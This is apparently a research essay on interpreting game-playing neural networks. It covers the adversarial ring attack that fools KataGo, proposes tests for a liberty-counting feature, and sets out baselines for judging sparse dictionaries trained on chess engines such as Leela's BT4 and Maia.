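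An attacker gets KataGo to build a large group that closes into a ring, then surrounds and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its winning chance at over 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. Wu suggested to Wang and colleagues that information about liberties passes from stone to stone around the ring, and that the network can't detect when this information has returned to its starting point. The network would then count the same liberties several times and evaluate the group as very safe.

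More training has not removed the weakness. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues trained KataGo and its attacker in turn for nine rounds. A new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the computation used to train the defended network, still won 81% of its games when KataGo searched 512 positions per move. It again won with a ring, though the details differed. The researchers also replaced the convolutional network with a transformer. According to the project's page *Vision transformer*, an attacker adapted to it won 78% of its games, so convolutions can't be the root cause. Wu's explanation could still hold if the transformer also learned to pass information along a group step by step.

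Wang and colleagues also looked for the weakness in KataGo's activations. They made pairs of boards where changing one or two stones opened or closed the ring without changing any group's liberties or the best move. At layer 26, two or three channels differed strongly across the entire board. The same channels differed between KataGo and a later version trained on ring positions. These channels showed nothing unusual in a control pair where the ring was already broken on both boards.

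But these channels may not represent the ring. Closing the ring also changes KataGo's estimate of who is winning, and a channel that tracks the expected result would change across the entire board too. A better control would be a pair of boards without rings whose evaluations differ by the same amount. Wang and colleagues also note that the version trained on ring positions begins to differ before layer 26, so these channels may not be the source of the error.

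### A proposed test for a liberty feature

Nobody seems to have run the following proposed experiment. It needs a dictionary for a KataGo network from before December 2022, when KataGo began training on ring positions, and preferably another for Leela Zero, which has the same weakness but no liberty planes.

The first step is to find a liberty feature on ordinary positions. Its average activation over a group's stones should rise with the group's number of liberties, but it may more closely follow the number of moves needed to capture the group. These numbers can differ because the attacker sometimes has to prepare before filling a liberty, so a group with two liberties can take three moves to capture. We should compare the feature with both numbers.

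The second step is to measure the feature on many pairs of boards like Wang and colleagues'. The game records on the project's page *Cyclic attack* are one source of positions. Suppose the group has three liberties on both boards and we convert the feature's strength into a number of liberties:

| What the feature represents | Ring open | Ring closed |
|---|---|---|
| The correct number, perhaps copied from the input | 3 | 3 |
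| A count that repeats around the ring | 3 | 6 or more |

The second result would support Wu's explanation. The feature would give the wrong number of liberties but accurately reflect the network's own count, so a rule that checks it against the true number would wrongly treat it as an error. If the feature stays at 3, the network has the correct number and the mistake arises elsewhere. That is quite possible in KataGo, because its input correctly marks the group once it is down to three liberties. The network often still evaluates the group as safe at that point.

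Repeated counting should also depend on the length of the ring. At two points per block, a signal takes 12 blocks to go around a ring of 24 stones and six to go around a ring of 12. With dictionaries at several depths, we could check whether the count starts to rise at an earlier block in shorter rings. KataGo's whole-board averages might blur this difference, but Leela Zero doesn't use such averages.

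The third step is to lower the feature's strength on the group's stones in the closed-ring position to its value in the open-ring position, without changing the other activations. KataGo has an extra output that predicts who will own each point at the end of the game, from 1 for the player to move to −1 for the opponent. Suppose this output is 0.95 for a doomed group of the player to move when the ring is closed and −0.90 when it is open. If lowering the feature changes 0.95 to −0.50, the feature accounts for 78% of the difference. In positions where the group can still escape, lowering the feature should also make the move that saves the group more likely. Changing an unrelated feature by the same amount should have much less effect.

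If no feature has this effect, the dictionary may have missed the relevant information. To check, we can replace the activations with the dictionary's reconstruction and see whether the network still misjudges the ring. If the mistake disappears, its cause was probably in the part that the dictionary failed to reconstruct. A dictionary trained on normal games could easily miss rings, because they are so rare in those games that representing them would do little to reduce its training loss.

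The same test is worth running on eyes, where the result may be clearer. Counting one eye twice would make a vulnerable group look permanently safe, whatever surrounds it. The effect of an inflated liberty count depends more on the position, because a group with many liberties can still be in trouble if it has no eyes and the groups around it are safe.

The rings used to find a feature should also differ from those used to test it. Tseng and colleagues found that KataGo's defences did not carry over well between variants, such as rings with a larger or smaller group inside, which people handle about equally easily. Running the test on one of the defended networks would show whether training had corrected the liberty count in general or only for the shapes used in training.

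## Testing a dictionary against baselines and in play

It makes sense to test a dictionary as a whole before searching it for a liberty feature or a plan feature. Training always produces a list of features, and a few will look meaningful on some boards even if the network doesn't use them. Comparing the features with the network's own channels requires no further training. Random baselines and repeated runs require training new dictionaries, and a test in play requires an engine that can run with the dictionary built in.

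### The network's own channels

Researchers turned to dictionaries because single units seemed unreadable. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) disputes this. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately, and argues that an apparent mixture is often one idea that has grown. For instance, a neuron for the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis, and the percentage depends on what counts as one job.

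In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at both what activates a neuron and what it adds to the output. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes the word "John" on inputs that have little in common, some about the password cracker John the Ripper and others about the author of the fourth Gospel.

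Other work on language models has found similar results. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons are as sparse a basis as autoencoder features. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, switched off the weakest 92% of neuron activations in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. But inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, tested 23 models and found that smaller ones need a larger share of their neurons to keep the loss within the same limit. The smallest Gemma 3 model needed 37.9% and the largest needed 21.5%. Poupart's network is far smaller than any of these, so the results may not apply to it.

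Of the networks in this debate, the most similar to Leela's residual networks is InceptionV1, a convolutional network for recognising images. When Cammarata changed its architecture but not its size or training data, almost every neuron in the last layer became easy to interpret. Leela Zero's persistent channels are another hint that units in a convolutional network can be interpretable.

To run the comparison on an engine, we could draw 50 features and 50 channels at random, hide which is which, and have chess players describe and rate them. A channel may be positive on most squares, while Poupart's average feature is active on only 3.6% of them, so we should count a channel as active only on the 3.6% of squares where its activation is strongest. We should also include the channels between the two convolutions of a block, which are the nearest equivalent of a transformer's neurons. If the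 channels are as readable as the features, the dictionary fails, because it is an imperfect copy of something we could have read directly.

Lin and colleagues made this comparison for BT4, and their features scored about twice as high as neurons for consistency. The features clearly passed this test, but the players judged each unit only by the positions where it was active. A neuron like the "John" one could always support the same move in very different positions and still get a low score. Rating each unit's effect on the move probabilities would be a fairer comparison.

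### Random networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found regions that seemed to respond to emotions, because it didn't correct for the number of comparisons. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn that sparse autoencoders and other methods can likewise produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

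The test is to give the network random weights, collect activations on the same positions, and train and score a second dictionary in the same way. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* did this for its chess and Othello models, with these best results:

| | Chess: coverage | Chess: board reconstruction | Othello: coverage | Othello: board reconstruction |
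|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionary, random network | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Dictionary, trained network | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probe, trained network | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

To measure coverage, the researchers found the feature that best predicts each fact, such as "there is a knight on f3", and averaged the F1 scores. To measure board reconstruction, they kept only features with at least 95% precision and checked how well those features together describe the whole board. The trained network's dictionary scores far higher than the random network's, but it doesn't capture some of the information that the probes recover.

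This test is harder to interpret for an engine. The chess and Othello models receive only lists of moves and have to compute where the pieces are. Leela's input already contains the board, and random weights would scramble that information but not erase it. A dictionary for a random BT4 might well have a feature for the opponent's knights, so Lin and colleagues' perfect score on that concept is weak evidence that the network learned it. The comparison should use concepts that take some computation, such as pins and mate threats. If the random network's dictionary matches those about as well, the test has not shown that the trained network's dictionary found anything learned.

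### Random directions

We can also keep the trained network and randomise part of the dictionary. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) compares ordinary dictionaries for language models with three restricted kinds. In the first, the feature directions are random and fixed. In the second, they can move, but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. In the third, the encoder weights are random and fixed, which largely predetermines when each feature is active.

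The table shows results for one type of autoencoder, with about 160 active features, on the middle layer of Gemma-2-2B. Probing measures how well the single best feature predicts a concept. Editing measures whether changing features can alter one fact, such as the country a city is in, without altering others.

| Dictionary | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
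| Directions near random | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Directions fixed at random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The features also remained readable. A language model wrote a description of each feature, and another used the description to predict which texts would activate the feature. The predictions were 90% accurate for the fully trained dictionary and 88% accurate for the one with directions near random. Even with a random encoder, about 30% of the features scored above 70%. If chess is similar, a random dictionary with 2,048 features would contain many readable ones, and Poupart's hand-picked examples don't show that his dictionary is any better.

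Korznikov and colleagues slightly overstate their result when they write that the baselines match trained dictionaries. Across two language models and three layers, full training was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. The second baseline also isn't very random, because a direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have 36% of its squared length in a newly learned direction. Still, the gaps are small enough that a good score means little without a baseline for comparison.

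For Leela, we would train the same three baselines on the engine's activations and compare each score separately. The activations after a residual block are never negative, so directions drawn evenly from the whole space would be an unfairly weak baseline. Korznikov and colleagues got better reconstructions when they drew their fixed directions to match the variation in the real activations. They didn't test transcoders, so their results don't apply directly to the BT4 dictionary.

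### Another seed, another size

An autoencoder starts from random weights, set by a number called the seed. If its features reflect the network's own structure, an autoencoder trained with a different seed should learn most of them again. Korznikov and colleagues cite earlier studies that found dictionaries highly sensitive to the seed.

We can match each live feature with the most similar direction in the second dictionary. A feature counts as returned if the match is mutual, the cosine similarity is above a limit such as 0.8, and the two features are active on the same squares. Here is an invented result:

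| Features in the first dictionary | Number | Returned |
|---|---|---|
| Active on over 1% of squares | 600 | 540 |
| Active on fewer | 1,200 | 300 |

Only 47% of all features return, but 90% of the common ones do. Researchers could then rely on the common features, but could rely on a rare one, such as a feature for a smothered mate, only if that feature itself returned.

Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When some features were much rarer than others, four types of autoencoder each had an explained variance of about 0.71. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true features, while TopK, the type Lin and colleagues use, recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most frequent. TopK's advantage didn't carry over to real language-model activations, where its random baselines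 came close to the trained version.

A regularity in the positions could produce the same feature every time, so a feature's reappearance doesn't prove that the network uses it. The same count should therefore be repeated for the random-network dictionary.

Recurrence is harder to score when the dictionary size changes, because of feature splitting, where one feature becomes a few narrower ones in a larger dictionary. The concept still counts as recovered if those narrower features together cover roughly the same squares as the original.

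Standard measures may not show what a larger dictionary gains or loses. In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, dictionaries with 4,096 and 8,192 features did equally well on the usual measures, but the larger ones were better at describing the board. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, found that features in larger dictionaries respond less reliably. They had a language model write new texts similar to those that activate a feature, then counted how many of the new texts activated it. Of 1,347 features with high readability scores, 82 responded to at most half of them. In chess, a program could make the new examples by changing details that shouldn't matter, such as a pawn on the far side of the board.

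### Putting the reconstruction back

None of these tests shows whether the dictionary contains what the engine needs to choose a move. To find out, we replace the activations on all 64 squares with the dictionary's reconstruction, run the remaining layers as usual, and see how the output changes.

*Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* measures the share of performance recovered as

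share recovered = (H₀ − H*) / (H₀ − H)

H is the original network's loss, H* is its loss with the reconstruction, and H₀ is its loss with the activations set to zero. For chess, the loss could be the average negative log probability of the correct moves in a set of puzzles. With invented numbers, suppose H is 0.8, H* is 1.4 and H₀ is 4.8:

(4.8 − 1.4) / (4.8 − 0.8) = 0.85

The share of loss recovered can be high even when the dictionary makes the network much worse at predicting moves. If replacing the activations with the dictionary's reconstruction raises the loss from 0.8 to 1.4, the typical probability of the correct move falls from 45% to 25%. The share also depends on the baseline loss, which is measured with the activations set to zero. If we use the average activation vector instead of zeros and the baseline loss is then 2.8, the share falls to 0.70. A study should therefore report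 all three losses as well as the share.

Move agreement is the share of positions in which the network's top move stays the same. Easy positions can inflate it. If agreement is 95% in 900 routine positions and 50% in 100 tactical ones, overall agreement is still 90.5%, so the two groups need separate figures.

Lin and colleagues provide a useful baseline for puzzles. Without search, the unmodified BT4 solves 99.6% of mate-in-one puzzles from Lichess, 97.0% of mates in two, 89.0% in three, 77.6% in four and 70.7% in five. If using the reconstruction left the mate-in-one score intact but halved the mate-in-five score, the dictionary would have kept the simple threats and lost the deeper ones.

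Finally, the modified network can play against the original, with neither using search. Each network always chooses the same move in a given position, so the games should start from many different openings, each played twice with colours reversed. A score of 36% for the modified network would mean a loss of about 100 Elo points.

The dictionary fails if play gets much worse. To help explain why, we can run a control that adds random noise of the same size as the reconstruction error to the original activations. If the noise harms play much less, the dictionary is losing information that matters more than average.

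Replacing one MLP's output in BT4 leaves the other modules and the skip connection intact, so even a poor transcoder might do little harm. Replacing all 30 modules at once is a better test of whether the dictionaries describe the whole network, because it lets their errors build up.

### Why an R² of 0.81 isn't enough

R² measures the size of the error but not its effect on the move. Poupart's squared error of 21.8 is 19% of the total variation, so the total variation is about 115 per square, or 7,340 for the whole board. Suppose a tactic depends on a contribution of length 3 on one square. If the dictionary loses that contribution, the squared error rises by 9 and R² falls by about 0.001. But if the contribution added 1 to the score of a winning sacrifice that led a quiet move by 0.5, the network would now play the quiet move.

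Removing a single feature can change which move BT4 prefers. In the position with the mate on h7, Lin and colleagues removed a first-layer feature for the player's own pawns, but only at g2. The mating move's probability rose from 28.8% to 90.6%, and the original top move's fell from 35.8% to 1.2%. The change helped BT4 here, but losing a feature elsewhere could just as easily hide a mate.

An R² of 0.81 could also be better than it looks. If the output heads ignore most of the missing 19%, the engine would play almost as well as before.

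### Which tests the published dictionaries have had

As far as the publications show, the dictionaries for chess networks have had few of these tests:

| Dictionary | Own units | Random baselines | Seeds and sizes | In play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poupart (Leela, residual) | Not given | Not given | Not given | Partial, no clear result |
| Lin and colleagues (BT4) | Passed | Not given | Not given | Not given |
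| Monroe and colleagues (Maia-3) | Not given | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| Playing Dumb (Maia-2) | Not given | Partial pass | Not given | Not given |

Poupart came closest to testing a dictionary in play. His puzzle ablation ran the network on reconstructions, but he didn't report how much the reconstructions alone hurt its performance. Lin and colleagues changed features inside BT4 but left the unreconstructed part of the activations in place, so their results don't show how well BT4 would play without it. Monroe and colleagues report a low reconstruction error for Maia-3, which makes a good result in play more likely but doesn't replace the test. For Maia-2, the chosen features beat random ones, but both groups came from the same trained dictionary, so the dictionary only partly passes the test against baselines.

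None of the four has clearly failed a test. The released files for Poupart's dictionary would be enough to compare it with channels and measure move agreement without new training.
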